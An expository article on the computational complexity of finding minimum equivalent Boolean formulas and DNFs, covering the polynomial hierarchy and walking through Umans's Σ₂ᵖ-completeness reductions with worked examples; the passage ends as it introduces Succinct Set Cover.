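# The Complexity of Finding the Smallest Equivalent Formula or Circuit

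## What it means to say that a formula cannot be made smaller

Formula minimization is the problem of finding the smallest formula that computes the same Boolean function as a given formula. It comes up in digital hardware design, where a smaller formula or circuit needs fewer components, and it has a long history in complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. To say that a formula cannot be made smaller is to say that every smaller formula computes a different function, and there are usually far too many smaller formulas to check one by one. Claude Shannon wrote in 1949 that designing circuits was hard and that proving a circuit was the most economical one was harder still, because of "the large number of essentially different networks available" (quoted in Arora and Barak, *Computational Complexity*, 2007).

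### Formulas, circuits and their sizes

A Boolean function takes a fixed number of inputs, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and returns 0 or 1. A formula describes such a function by combining variables with AND, OR and NOT. Below, xy means "x and y", x ∨ y means "x or y", and x̄ means "not x". A literal is a variable or a negated variable.

The size of a formula is the number of variable occurrences in it. The formula xy ∨ x̄z has size 4, because x occurs twice. Jaakkola (2026), in *Propositional formula minimization is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete under many-one reductions*, uses this measure. Negations and the constants "true" and "false" do not count, so pushing negations inward until they apply only to variables (the negation of xy becomes x̄ ∨ ȳ) does not change the size.

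A disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a formula with two levels, an OR of terms where each term is an AND of literals. Its size can mean either the number of literals or the number of terms.

A circuit is a network of logic gates, and its size is the number of gates. Unlike in a formula, the output of one gate may feed several others. *Modal Fragments*, a 2026 paper on logical languages, draws the same distinction with graphs, representing a formula either as a tree or as a directed acyclic graph in which a repeated part appears only once. For example, let u stand for (x ∨ y) ∧ ¬(xy), which is true when exactly one of x and y is true. Then (u ∨ z) ∧ ¬(uz) is true when an odd number of x, y and z are true. A circuit can build u once, with four gates, and use it twice, for a total of eight gates. A formula of this shape has to contain u twice, which takes twelve gates.

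What counts as smallest depends on which kinds of formula or circuit are allowed. The DNF xy ∨ xz has four literals, and no equivalent DNF has fewer, but the equivalent formula x(y ∨ z), which is not a DNF, has three. In what follows, a minimum object is one with no smaller equivalent *of the same kind*.

### Checking that two formulas agree

Two formulas are equivalent if they give the same output on every input. For example, the DNF xy ∨ x̄z ∨ yz, which has six literals, is equivalent to xy ∨ x̄z, which has four. With three variables there are only eight inputs, so one can check this by trying them all.

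| x y z | xy | x̄z | yz | xy ∨ x̄z ∨ yz | xy ∨ x̄z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns agree, so the term yz is unnecessary. We can also see this without the table, because if y and z are both true, then xy is true when x is true, and x̄z is true when x is false.

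Any formula for this function needs at least four variable occurrences. The output depends on all three variables, so each must occur. When y = 1 and z = 0, the output equals x, and when y = 0 and z = 1, it equals x̄. Once negations apply only to variables, a formula that contains x but not x̄ can never switch from 1 to 0 when x goes from 0 to 1, and a formula that contains x̄ but not x can never switch from 0 to 1. The formula must therefore contain both x and x̄, which together with y and z makes four occurrences.

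With 100 variables, the table would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a machine that checked a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years. Software often proves large formulas equivalent without a full table, much as the argument about yz avoided one. But nobody knows a method that always finds such an argument quickly, or a reason why a short argument should always exist.

Disproving equivalence, by contrast, takes only one input on which the two formulas differ. For example, xy ∨ x̄z ∨ yz cannot be shortened to xy ∨ yz, because on the input x = 0, y = 0, z = 1 the original gives 1 and the replacement gives 0. Such a counterexample may be hard to find, but once found it is easy to check, even with 100 variables.

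Complexity theory captures this asymmetry with two classes, NP and coNP. NP contains the problems whose *yes* answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input length. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some input makes a given formula true. Any such input is a proof. coNP contains the problems whose *no* answers have such proofs. Equivalence is in coNP because an input on which two formulas differ proves that they are not equivalent.

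Equivalence is also among the hardest problems in coNP, even when both formulas are DNFs. Deciding whether an AND of clauses, each an OR of literals, is satisfiable is NP-complete, meaning as hard as anything in NP. The negation of such a formula is a DNF of the same size, and the original is unsatisfiable exactly when this DNF is equivalent to the constant "true". A fast test for equivalence of DNFs would therefore also decide satisfiability. Most researchers believe that NP and coNP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are different, no proof system has short proofs of equivalence for all pairs of equivalent DNFs.

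### Three statements and their quantifiers

Writing out the claims with "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃) makes the difficulty of minimization easier to see. Here C and D are formulas, and x now stands for a whole input, with a value for every variable.

| Statement | With its quantifiers | Class |
|---|---|---|
| D is equivalent to C | ∀x: D(x) = C(x) | coNP |
| C has an equivalent of size at most k | ∃D of size at most k, ∀x: D(x) = C(x) | Σ₂ᵖ |
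| C is minimum | ∀D smaller than C, ∃x: D(x) ≠ C(x) | Π₂ᵖ |

Minimum Equivalent Expression (MEE) is the problem of deciding whether C has an equivalent of size at most k. If it does, one such equivalent, D, can serve as proof. To verify D, one must check that it agrees with C on every input, which is the coNP-complete problem just described.

A smaller D refutes the claim that C is minimum only if D is equivalent to C. Proving the claim directly would require finding, for every smaller candidate, an input on which it differs from C. With 100 variables there are 200 literals, so a single tree shape with fifty leaves can be filled in 200⁵⁰ ways, more than 10¹¹⁵. For xy ∨ x̄z, an argument about the signs of x made this search unnecessary, but no general method for finding such arguments is known.

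Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems with the ∃∀ pattern. In the definition that Arora and Barak give, a problem belongs to Σ₂ᵖ if there is a polynomial-time test M such that the answer for an instance w is yes exactly when

∃u ∀v: M(w, u, v) = 1,

where u and v range over strings of length at most polynomial in the length of w. For MEE, u is the candidate D, v is the input x, and M evaluates both formulas and compares the results. The length limit does no harm: if k is at least the size of C, the answer is trivially yes, so D never has to be longer than C. Π₂ᵖ has the pattern ∀u ∃v instead, and it contains exactly the problems whose complements, with yes and no exchanged, are in Σ₂ᵖ.

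Σ₂ᵖ is also the class NP^NP, which is NP with access to an NP oracle, an imagined subroutine that answers any NP question in one step. An NP^NP procedure can solve a Σ₂ᵖ problem by guessing u, asking the oracle whether some v makes the test fail, and accepting if the answer is "no". Conversely, any NP^NP procedure can be put in Σ₂ᵖ form by guessing its whole run in advance, including the oracle's answers and a short proof for each "yes". Each "no" means that no such proof exists, and a single "for all v" can cover all of these conditions together.

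Further alternations of ∃ and ∀ give Σ₃ᵖ, Σ₄ᵖ and so on, each with a matching Π class. This sequence is the polynomial hierarchy. NP and coNP form its first level, and Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ form its second. Researchers conjecture that every level is strictly larger than the one before, but they cannot prove it for any level. If two successive levels were equal, all the higher levels would equal them too, and the hierarchy would "collapse". In particular, if P = NP, every problem in NP would have a polynomial-time algorithm, and so would minimization, because the inner check "for all x, D(x) = C(x)" would run in polynomial time, which would put MEE in NP.

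Placing MEE in Σ₂ᵖ gives only an upper limit on its difficulty. Reductions can give a lower limit. A many-one reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation of each instance of A into one instance of B with the same answer. B is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to B, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class.

MEE is hard for coNP, by a simple reduction from the problem of deciding whether a formula F is true on every input. The reduction first evaluates F on the input of all zeros. If the result is 0, then F is not always true, and the reduction outputs a fixed instance of MEE whose answer is no. If the result is 1, it outputs F together with k = 0. Only constants have size 0, and F cannot be constantly false, so the answer is yes exactly when F is always true. Schaefer and Umans (2002) call this hardness result trivial in *Completeness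 in the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy*, a catalogue of problems at the second level and above.

A Turing reduction from A to B is more permissive than a many-one reduction. It is a polynomial-time algorithm for A that may put several questions about B to a subroutine, choose later questions based on earlier answers, and process the answers in any way. For example, an algorithm with a satisfiability subroutine can decide whether F is always true by asking whether the negation of F is satisfiable and reversing the answer. A many-one reduction may not reverse the answer, and if one existed from "always true" to satisfiability, NP would equal coNP. The difference matters for MEE. Buchfuhrer (2008), in *The complexity of formula minimization*, reported a Turing reduction and knew of no simple way to replace it with a many-one reduction.

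### Why passing local tests is not enough

A natural way to shrink a large DNF is to look for a term one can delete, or a literal one can drop from a term, without changing the function. A DNF is irredundant if no term can be deleted. An implicant of a function is a term that forces the function to be true, and it is prime if dropping any literal would stop it from being an implicant. Some minimum DNF always consists only of prime implicants, as Kalla notes in *Two-Level Logic Optimization*, a set of lecture slides on circuit design. This is because one can drop a literal from any term that is not prime and keep the same function with the same number of terms.

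It is tempting to conclude that a DNF which is irredundant, and whose terms are all prime, must be minimum. It need not be. Take the function that is true when x, y and z are not all equal, so that it is false only on 000 and 111. Here is one DNF for it, with four terms and eight literals:

xȳ ∨ x̄y ∨ xz̄ ∨ x̄z.

Every term is prime. If one drops a literal, a single literal remains, which is true on either 111 or 000, where the function is false. Every term is also needed: only xȳ covers the input 101, only x̄y covers 010, only xz̄ covers 110, and only x̄z covers 001. Yet the function has a DNF with three terms and six literals:

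xȳ ∨ yz̄ ∨ x̄z.

Deletions alone cannot turn the longer DNF into the shorter one. One has to replace the two terms x̄y and xz̄ with the single new term yz̄. Six literals is the minimum, even for formulas that are not DNFs, because each of the three variables must occur both with and without negation, by the earlier argument about signs.

The eight-literal DNF also shows that it is much easier to certify that no single deletion is possible than that a DNF is minimum. Six inputs (000, 111, 101, 010, 110 and 001) prove that deleting any one literal or term would change the function, and each input is quick to check. Any DNF with this property has a similar short proof, using one input for each literal and one for each term. No short proofs are known in general for the claim that a DNF is minimum. An optimizer that stops when it finds no further deletion has therefore shown only that no single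 deletion is possible, not that the DNF is minimum.

Even a local test can be computationally hard. One example is testing whether a term T is a prime implicant of an arbitrary formula F, which need not be a DNF containing T. T must be an implicant of F, which is a coNP condition because it concerns all inputs. For each literal in T, there must also be an input that shows the literal cannot be removed, which is an NP condition. Problems that combine one NP condition with one coNP condition form the class DP, which Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced in the 1980s, as Riege and Rothe (2006) recount in *Completeness in the Boolean Hierarchy*. Goldsmith, Hagen and Mundhenk proved in *Complexity of DNF minimization and isomorphism testing for monotone formulas* that testing for a prime implicant is DP-complete. It is therefore at least as hard as either satisfiability or equivalence, but still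 below the second level of the polynomial hierarchy if the usual conjectures hold.

### Where the hierarchy came from

The polynomial hierarchy arose partly from this problem. In 1972 Larry Stockmeyer, then a student at MIT, and his advisor Albert Meyer published a paper whose title refers to the equivalence of regular expressions with squaring. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in his blog post *Favorite Theorems* (2005), judges the second half of the paper more influential. It introduced MINIMAL, the set of Boolean formulas that have no shorter equivalent formula. Neither MINIMAL nor its complement seemed to belong to NP. But with an oracle for equivalence, one can guess a shorter formula and check whether it is equivalent to the original, which suggested a class above NP and then a series of such classes. In *Beyond NP* (2005), a longer retrospective on Stockmeyer's work, Fortnow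 places MINIMAL itself in NP^NP. However, the guessing procedure recognizes the formulas that are *not* minimal, so the complement is in NP^NP and MINIMAL is in Π₂ᵖ.

Meyer and Stockmeyer also found a complete problem for every level. For Σ₂ᵖ it is the set of true statements of the form "there is a u such that for all v, F(u, v)", where F is a Boolean formula. They suggested only that these problems "may provide a useful intermediate step" towards natural ones. Formula minimization was the obvious natural candidate, but proving it complete took a long time. Michael Garey and David Johnson used the problem in 1979 to motivate the second level in *Computers and Intractability*, the standard guide to NP-completeness, and listed its exact complexity as open. In *The minimization problem for Boolean formulas*, Hemaspaandra and Wechsung (1997) still described the earlier lower bounds as trivial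 and "coNP lower bounds at best".

In this literature, "the minimization problem" can mean either of two problems. MEE takes a formula and a number k and is in Σ₂ᵖ, while MINIMAL takes only a formula and is in Π₂ᵖ. The completeness theorems are about MEE and its version for DNFs. Schaefer and Umans listed the complexity of MINIMAL as unknown in the October 2008 edition of their catalogue, and Arora and Barak mention a conjecture that its DNF version is complete for Π₂ᵖ. The number k makes hardness easier to prove, because whoever constructs the instance can choose k and does not have to produce a formula that is itself minimum when the answer should be "minimum". Christopher Umans used that freedom in 1998 to settle the DNF version of MEE.

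## Umans's proof for two-level formulas

Umans (2001), in *The Minimum Equivalent DNF Problem and Shortest Implicants*, proved that deciding whether a DNF has an equivalent DNF of size at most k is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as Stockmeyer had conjectured. The theorem holds whether size means the number of literals or the number of terms. Umans first presented the result at the 1998 Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science.

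As with MEE, membership in Σ₂ᵖ is easy to show. Proving hardness is more difficult and takes two reductions. The first goes from the quantified statements that Meyer and Stockmeyer had shown to be complete to a problem about shortening a single implicant, and the second goes from that problem to DNF minimization.

### Why the proof needs a lower bound

A reduction to DNF minimization translates an instance of some other problem into a DNF ψ and a number K. If the original answer is yes, ψ must have an equivalent DNF with at most K terms, which one can prove by writing it down. If the original answer is no, one must prove that no DNF with K or fewer terms is equivalent to ψ, including DNFs whose terms look nothing like those of ψ. This second case therefore requires a lower bound on the size of every DNF equivalent to ψ. Buchfuhrer gives this as a reason why completeness proofs for minimization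 problems have been hard to find. He adds that the bound may be weak. It only has to rule out DNFs with K or fewer terms, and only for functions designed for the reduction.

There is a simple way to prove such bounds for DNFs. The function that is true when x, y and z are not all equal again serves as an example. It has the three-term DNF xȳ ∨ yz̄ ∨ x̄z, and it is true on the inputs 100, 010 and 001. A term that is true on both 100 and 010 cannot contain x or y, negated or not, because the two inputs differ in both variables. It can contain at most z̄, so it is also true on 000, where the function is false. The same argument works for the other two pairs. No term of a correct DNF can therefore cover two of the three inputs, so every DNF for this function has at least three terms.

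Part of the construction below works in the same way, using inputs that cannot share a term.

### From a quantified statement to a shorter implicant

The intermediate problem is Shortest Implicant Core. Given a DNF φ, an implicant X of φ and a number k, the task is to decide whether some part of X with at most k literals is still an implicant of φ. For example, let φ = x₁y ∨ x₁ȳ and X = x₁x₂. Since y is either true or false, φ is equivalent to x₁, so x₁ alone is an implicant and the answer for k = 1 is yes. The answer for k = 0 is no, because the empty term would be an implicant only if φ were always true.

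Dropping literals one at a time until no more can go does not always find the shortest part. If φ = x₁ ∨ x₂x₃ and X = x₁x₂x₃, dropping x₁ first leaves x₂x₃, which is prime but longer than the shortest part, x₁. One has to choose which literals to keep and then check a condition on all inputs. De Haan and Szeider (2014), in *Fixed-Parameter Tractable Reductions to SAT*, give a closely related reduction in which choosing a part of X corresponds directly to choosing values for the "there is" variables of a quantified statement.

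Here is a short way to turn that parallel into a proof. Take a statement

∃v ∀y: F(v, y),

where v stands for n variables v₁, …, vₙ and F is a DNF. These statements remain complete for Σ₂ᵖ even if every term of F has at most three literals. (Schaefer and Umans list the complementary problem, with "for all" in front and an AND of clauses inside, and credit it to Stockmeyer and to Wrathall.) For each vᵢ, introduce two new variables, pᵢ and qᵢ, and let X be the AND of all 2n of them. Keeping pᵢ will mean vᵢ = 1, and keeping qᵢ will mean vᵢ = 0. The target length is n, which leaves room for one choice per variable.

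The DNF φ also has new variables w₁, …, wₙ. Write N for w̄₁w̄₂…w̄ₙ, which is true when every w variable is 0. The terms of φ are:

- wᵢpᵢ and wᵢqᵢ, for each i from 1 to n
- Np₁q₁
- Nt′ for each term t of F, where t′ is t with pᵢ in place of vᵢ and qᵢ in place of v̄ᵢ

X is an implicant of φ, as the problem requires. Suppose that all the p and q variables are 1. If some wᵢ is 1, then wᵢpᵢ is true, and if every w variable is 0, then Np₁q₁ is true.

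Now suppose the quantified statement is true, and let v be a choice that works. Keeping pᵢ where vᵢ = 1 and qᵢ where vᵢ = 0 gives a part of X with n literals. Whenever these literals are true, φ is also true. If some wᵢ is 1, then wᵢpᵢ or wᵢqᵢ is true. If every w variable is 0, then for any y some term t of F is true on (v, y), which makes Nt′ true.

Conversely, suppose some part X′ of X with at most n literals is an implicant. Then φ is true whatever values the other variables have, so we may set every p and q variable outside X′ to 0. If wᵢ is 1 and the other w variables are 0, only the terms wᵢpᵢ and wᵢqᵢ can be true, so X′ contains pᵢ or qᵢ. This holds for every i, and X′ has at most n literals, so it contains exactly one literal from each pair and defines values for v₁, …, vₙ. If every w variable is 0 instead, the term Np₁q₁ is false because whichever of p₁ and q₁ is missing from X′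 is 0. So for every y some term Nt′ is true, which makes t true on (v, y). The quantified statement is therefore true.

The smallest case shows what the terms do. For F = vy ∨ vȳ, the statement is true because v = 1 works. The reduction produces

φ = wp ∨ wq ∨ w̄pq ∨ w̄py ∨ w̄pȳ

with X = pq and target length 1. The literal p is an implicant, since wp covers the case w = 1, and w̄py and w̄pȳ cover the case w = 0. The literal q is not, because φ is false when q = 1 and p = w = 0.

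In a 1999 paper, Umans used a more elaborate encoding, with many copies of the y variables, because he also wanted to show that the shortest length is hard to approximate. The encoding above is enough for exact lengths.

### From an implicant to a DNF

The second reduction has to turn the length of an implicant into the size of a DNF. This version is from *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σp2 minimization problems* (Dick and Umans, 2009), which tightened Umans's earlier construction. Let x₁, x₂, … be the variables in X, all unnegated, as in the reduction above.

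The idea is to build a DNF in which each xᵢ has its own terms, containing x̄ᵢ. If φ has a shorter implicant X′, one can delete the terms for every xᵢ outside X′. Since X′ is an implicant of φ, every input either makes φ true or sets some variable in X′ to 0. So φ and the terms for the variables in X′ together cover everything that the deleted terms covered.

The construction begins by multiplying out φ ∧ ¬X into a DNF. Since ¬X is the OR of all the x̄ᵢ, each resulting term is a term of φ with one x̄ᵢ added. Removing the contradictory terms, which contain both a variable and its negation, leaves the terms s₁, …, sₘ.

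It then adds two kinds of new variables. There are m variables a₁, …, aₘ, and there are 2ℓ variables z₁, z₂, …, where ℓ is log₂ m rounded up. Each sᵢ gets a *tag* Tᵢ, which is an AND of exactly ℓ of the z variables, and no two tags are the same. There are always enough tags. For m = 1,000, for example, ℓ is 10, and one can choose 10 of 20 variables in 184,756 ways. Write Z for the AND of all the z variables. The constructed DNF ψ consists of

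- the *tagged terms* sᵢTᵢ, for i from 1 to m
- the *choice terms* x̄ᵢaⱼZ, for every xᵢ in X and every j from 1 to m

The formula ψ has m tagged terms, plus m choice terms for each variable in X, which makes m(|X| + 1) terms in total, where |X| is the number of literals in X. Both m and this total are polynomial in the size of the original instance, because m is at most |X| times the number of terms of φ.

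To show that the construction is a many-one reduction from Shortest Implicant Core, we need to prove that **X has a part of length at most k that is an implicant of φ if and only if ψ has an equivalent DNF with at most m(k + 1) terms**.

For φ = x₁y ∨ x₁ȳ and X = x₁x₂, multiplying φ by x̄₁ ∨ x̄₂ gives four products. Two of them contain both x₁ and x̄₁. The other two are x₁x̄₂y and x₁x̄₂ȳ, so m = 2. Two z variables are enough, and the tags are z₁ and z₂. The result is a DNF with six terms:

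| Term of ψ | Where it comes from | In the smaller DNF? |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x̄₂yz₁ | x₁x̄₂y with tag z₁ | yes |
| x₁x̄₂ȳz₂ | x₁x̄₂ȳ with tag z₂ | yes |
| x̄₁a₁z₁z₂ | choice term for x₁ and a₁ | yes |
| x̄₁a₂z₁z₂ | choice term for x₁ and a₂ | yes |
| x̄₂a₁z₁z₂ | choice term for x₂ and a₁ | no |
| x̄₂a₂z₁z₂ | choice term for x₂ and a₂ | no |

The shorter implicant is x₁, so k = 1, and the claim promises an equivalent with 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 terms. It is the DNF

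x₁x̄₂yz₁ ∨ x₁x̄₂ȳz₂ ∨ x̄₁a₁z₁z₂ ∨ x̄₁a₂z₁z₂.

To check it, we only need to look at inputs on which a deleted term is true. If x̄₂a₁z₁z₂ is true, then x₂ = 0 and a₁ = z₁ = z₂ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the term x̄₁a₁z₁z₂ is true. When x₁ = 1, either y = 1 and x₁x̄₂yz₁ is true, or y = 0 and x₁x̄₂ȳz₂ is true. The same argument with a₂ in place of a₁ covers the other deleted term.

Keeping the terms for x₂ and deleting those for x₁ would not have worked, because x₂ is not an implicant of φ. When x₁, y and a₂ are 0 and x₂, a₁, z₁ and z₂ are 1, the only true term in the original ψ is x̄₁a₁z₁z₂, so deleting it would make the formula false.

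### A short implicant gives a small DNF

The general proof of this direction follows the example. Let X′ be a part of X with k literals that is an implicant of φ. The new DNF keeps all m tagged terms, but keeps the choice terms x̄ᵢaⱼZ only for the xᵢ in X′. There are mk of these choice terms, so the DNF has m(k + 1) terms. All of its terms come from ψ, so it is false wherever ψ is false.

We still have to show that the new DNF is true on every input that makes a deleted term x̄ᵢaⱼZ true. On such an input, xᵢ = 0, aⱼ = 1 and all the z variables are 1. If some variable xₗ in X′ is 0, then x̄ₗaⱼZ is true, and the new DNF still contains that term. If every variable in X′ is 1, φ is true because X′ is an implicant, and X is false because xᵢ = 0. So φ ∧ ¬X is true, which means that some sᵣ is true. Its tag Tᵣ is also true because all the z variables are 1, so the tagged term sᵣTᵣ is true.

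### A small DNF gives a short implicant

This direction contains the lower bound. Let E be any DNF equivalent to ψ with at most m(k + 1) terms, which need not come from ψ. We may assume that none of them is contradictory. We will show that at least m terms of E are used to cover φ ∧ ¬X, and then obtain a short implicant from the others.

A term of E is *a-free* if it contains no unnegated a variable, though it may contain āⱼ. For each i, let Aᵢ be an input on which sᵢ is true, the z variables in the tag Tᵢ are 1, the other z variables are 0, and all the a variables are 0. The tagged term sᵢTᵢ is true on Aᵢ, so some term e of E is also true there. Since the a variables are all 0, e is a-free. Since the z variables outside Tᵢ are also 0, e contains none of them unnegated.

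The term e must contain every z variable in Tᵢ. If one were missing, we could change it to 0 and e would still be true. But then fewer than ℓ of the z variables would be 1, and ψ is false on every such input, because each of its terms is true only when at least ℓ of them are 1. So the unnegated z variables in e are exactly those in Tᵢ. No two tags are the same, so the terms for A₁, …, Aₘ are all different, and E has at least m a-free terms.

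The z variables prevent a DNF from merging several of the s terms into one. Without them, x₁x̄₂y ∨ x₁x̄₂ȳ in the example would shrink to x₁x̄₂. Because they block such merging, any DNF needs at least m terms to cover φ ∧ ¬X.

The a-free terms cover φ ∧ ¬X, and they are true only where φ is true. Suppose an a-free term is true on some input. If we change all the a variables to 0, the term stays true, so ψ is true on the changed input. The choice terms are all false there, so some tagged term must be true. Tagged terms contain no a variables, so the same tagged term was true on the original input, and therefore so was φ.

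Setting aside the a-free terms leaves at most m(k + 1) − m = mk terms, each containing some aⱼ without negation. Each also contains x̄ᵢ for some xᵢ in X. Otherwise the term could be true with every variable in X set to 1, but that setting makes ψ false because every term of ψ contains some x̄ᵢ. We label each remaining term with one such pair (i, j). Since there are at most mk labelled terms and m possible values of j, some j occurs in the labels of at most k terms. For that j, let X′ be the set of xᵢ for which some term has the label (i, j). Then X′ has at most k literals.

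Suppose that X′ were not an implicant of φ. Then there would be an input on which every variable in X′ is 1 and φ is false. Neither the a variables nor the z variables occur in φ, so we can set aⱼ and all the z variables to 1 and the other a variables to 0. Because X is an implicant and φ is false, some xᵢ in X is 0, which makes the choice term x̄ᵢaⱼZ true. So ψ is true. But every term of E is false:

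- an a-free term is true only where φ is true
- a term whose label contains some other j′ needs aⱼ′ = 1, and aⱼ′ is 0
- a term with the label (i, j) contains x̄ᵢ for an xᵢ in X′, and that xᵢ is 1

This contradicts the equivalence of E and ψ. So X′ is an implicant of φ with at most k literals, which completes the proof.

In the example, the argument also shows that four terms are the minimum. An equivalent formula with three terms would have at least two a-free terms and so at most one other, which means a₁ or a₂ would have no labelled term. The corresponding X′ would be empty and φ would have to be always true, but φ is false whenever x₁ = 0.

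The a variables create m copies of the same choice. A DNF could use different literals of X for different copies, but at least one copy must use no more terms than the average, and a copy with few terms yields a short implicant. Exact minimization can be proved hard without the copies, since the same argument works with a single a variable, the tags, and the threshold m + k. It can also be proved hard with m copies and no z variables. The number of terms covering φ ∧ ¬X would then be somewhere between 1 and m, but this range is smaller than the m terms added by increasing k by 1. The copies become important for approximation, because without them the difference between a short implicant and a long one would be small compared with the m terms that are always needed.

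The step from φ to φ ∧ ¬X, by contrast, is essential. If the tagged terms came from φ itself, the short term aⱼZ would be an implicant of ψ, because on every input either φ is true or some variable in X is 0. This term could replace all the choice terms for aⱼ, and the size of the smallest DNF would no longer depend on k. In ψ as constructed, aⱼZ is not an implicant, because ψ is false whenever all the variables in X are 1.

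### Shortest implicants of formulas and of DNFs

Shortest Implicant Core restricts the answer to literals of a given X. Without that restriction, the problem is called Shortest Implicant, which is to decide, given a function and a number k, whether the function has an implicant with at most k literals. Its complexity depends on how the input describes the function. As Schaefer and Umans report, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the input is a circuit, and Umans later proved the same for formulas. If the input is a DNF, the problem is complete for GC(log² n, coNP), a class between coNP and Σ₂ᵖ. GC stands for "guess and check". Problems in this class have the same ∃∀ pattern as those in Σ₂ᵖ, but the guessed object may have only about log² n bits, where n is the input length.

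Without X, the first reduction no longer works, because its DNF contains the terms wᵢpᵢ, each of which is an implicant with two literals whether or not the quantified statement is true. To make the unrestricted problem hard, one has to make the w and y variables useless to a short implicant. One can do this by replacing each of them with the parity (exclusive OR) of n + 1 new variables. An implicant with at most n literals cannot fix all n + 1 variables in any group, so each parity can still be 0 or 1, and only the p and q variables are useful. Negated p and q literals do not help, since φ contains these variables only without negation. The short implicants are therefore again the choices of v that make the quantified statement true.

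A formula with AND, OR and NOT can express the parity of r variables using roughly r² variable occurrences, so this replacement keeps the formula polynomial in size. A DNF for parity needs 2ʳ⁻¹ terms, so the replacement does not work when the input must be a DNF.

A counting argument shows that no other trick works for DNFs either, if the usual conjectures hold. Let φ be a DNF with m terms, none of them contradictory, and let C be one of its shortest implicants. Suppose we set the literals of C to true and choose the values of the other variables at random. A term with r literals outside C is then true with probability at most 1/2ʳ. If every term had more than log₂ m literals outside C, these probabilities would add up to less than 1, so some input would make C true and φ false, which is impossible because C is an implicant. So some term t has at most log₂ m literals outside C. Since t is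 itself an implicant, C cannot be longer than t, so C has at most log₂ m literals outside t.

Some term of the DNF can be turned into a shortest implicant by removing at most log₂ m literals and adding at most log₂ m others. For a DNF with 1,024 terms, this takes at most ten removals and ten additions, even if the terms have hundreds of literals. Naming a literal takes about log n bits, and there are at most 2 log₂ m literals to name, so a guess of order log² n bits is enough.

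There are only about nˡᵒᵍ ⁿ guesses of log² n bits, far fewer than the exponentially many candidates in a typical Σ₂ᵖ problem. An algorithm with an NP oracle could try them all in slightly more than polynomial time. If Shortest Implicant for DNFs were Σ₂ᵖ-complete, every problem in Σ₂ᵖ would have such an algorithm, which would be very surprising. The argument does not apply to Shortest Implicant Core. There, the terms of φ usually contain literals outside X, so they are not allowed as answers, and the shortest allowed implicant may be much longer than any term of φ.

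### Counting literals, deleting terms and leaving DNFs behind

The m(k + 1) construction applies to the number of terms. Dick and Umans extend it to the number of literals by observing that all the terms have similar lengths. In the instances they use, each term of φ has a constant number of literals, so each term of ψ has at most a constant times log m. In any equivalent DNF, each term has at least log m literals, because ψ is false when too few z variables are 1. The smallest number of literals is therefore log m times the smallest number of terms, up to a constant factor. This estimate is not precise enough to distinguish k from k + 1, but it suffices because Shortest Implicant Core is Σ₂ᵖ-hard even to approximate.

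A similar construction shows that minimization remains hard for an optimizer that may only delete whole terms. The goal in this problem, called Irredundant, is to find the smallest set of terms of a given DNF whose OR is still equivalent to it. Many practical methods for shrinking DNFs solve this problem as a step, according to Buchfuhrer. Dick and Umans can build the tagged terms from φ directly, since the shortcut aⱼZ is not one of the given terms and so is not allowed. Each tagged term is the only term that is true on some input where sᵢ is true and exactly the z variables in its tag are 1. An optimizer must therefore keep all m tagged terms and can only choose which choice terms to delete. Whether any single deletion preserves equivalence is a coNP question, and the second quantifier comes from having to choose the best set of deletions.

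Schaefer and Umans list Irredundant as Σ₂ᵖ-complete even when the given DNF is always true and has three literals per term. The smallest equivalent formula is then the constant "true", but it is still hard to find the smallest set of the given terms that covers all inputs. The proofs for general formulas start from Succinct Set Cover, a similar covering problem.

Umans's theorem does not by itself extend to formulas of greater depth, because a lower bound on DNF size is not a lower bound on formula size. In the four-term example, a general formula can combine the two choice terms into x̄₁(a₁ ∨ a₂)z₁z₂, which has five variable occurrences instead of eight, and the tagged terms into x₁x̄₂(yz₁ ∨ ȳz₂), which has six instead of eight. The choice terms always factor in this way, so the m copies no longer multiply the choice's contribution to the formula's size. The tagged terms are a more serious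 problem, because how far they can shrink depends on φ, and there is no general way to compute that amount and include it in the threshold when constructing the instance.

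## The proofs for formulas of any depth

In 1997, a year before Umans's theorem on DNFs, Hemaspaandra and Wechsung proved that MEE for general formulas is hard for *parallel access to NP*. This is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an NP oracle if it must submit all its questions before seeing any answers. Their result was the first lower bound for general formulas stronger than coNP-hardness, and Dunne (2009), in *On Constructing Minimal Formulae*, calls it the first non-trivial lower bound for the problem.

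Dunne shows that such algorithms can decide whether a formula F is equivalent to a single AND, or a single OR, of literals. For the AND, assuming that F is satisfiable, a simple method is to ask, for each literal, whether F can be true while the literal is false. If not, F forces that literal to be true. F is equivalent to an AND of literals exactly when the forced literals together also force F to be true, which takes one more question to check. That question depends on the earlier answers, so this method needs two rounds, but Dunne proves that one round is enough.

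Parallel access to NP lies inside both Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ. The 1997 theorem therefore left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm with a satisfiability subroutine could solve MEE. Ruling that out requires a proof that MEE is hard for Σ₂ᵖ itself, along with the assumption that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse.

### Covering all inputs with a few formulas

The proofs of Σ₂ᵖ-hardness start from *Succinct Set Cover*, a version of the set cover problem. The ordinary problem is to decide, given a list of sets and a number k, whether some k of the sets together contain every point. In Succinct Set Cover, the points are the truth assignments to a group of variables, and each set consists of the assignments that make a certain formula true. An instance consists of a number k and a list of DNFs θ₁, …, θₙ, which have at most three literals per term and whose OR is always true. The question is whether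 the OR of some k of these DNFs is always true.

For example, let θ₁ = a, θ₂ = ā and θ₃ = c. The first two cover every input, since a is either true or false. None of the three covers every input alone, so the answer is yes for k = 2 and no for k = 1.

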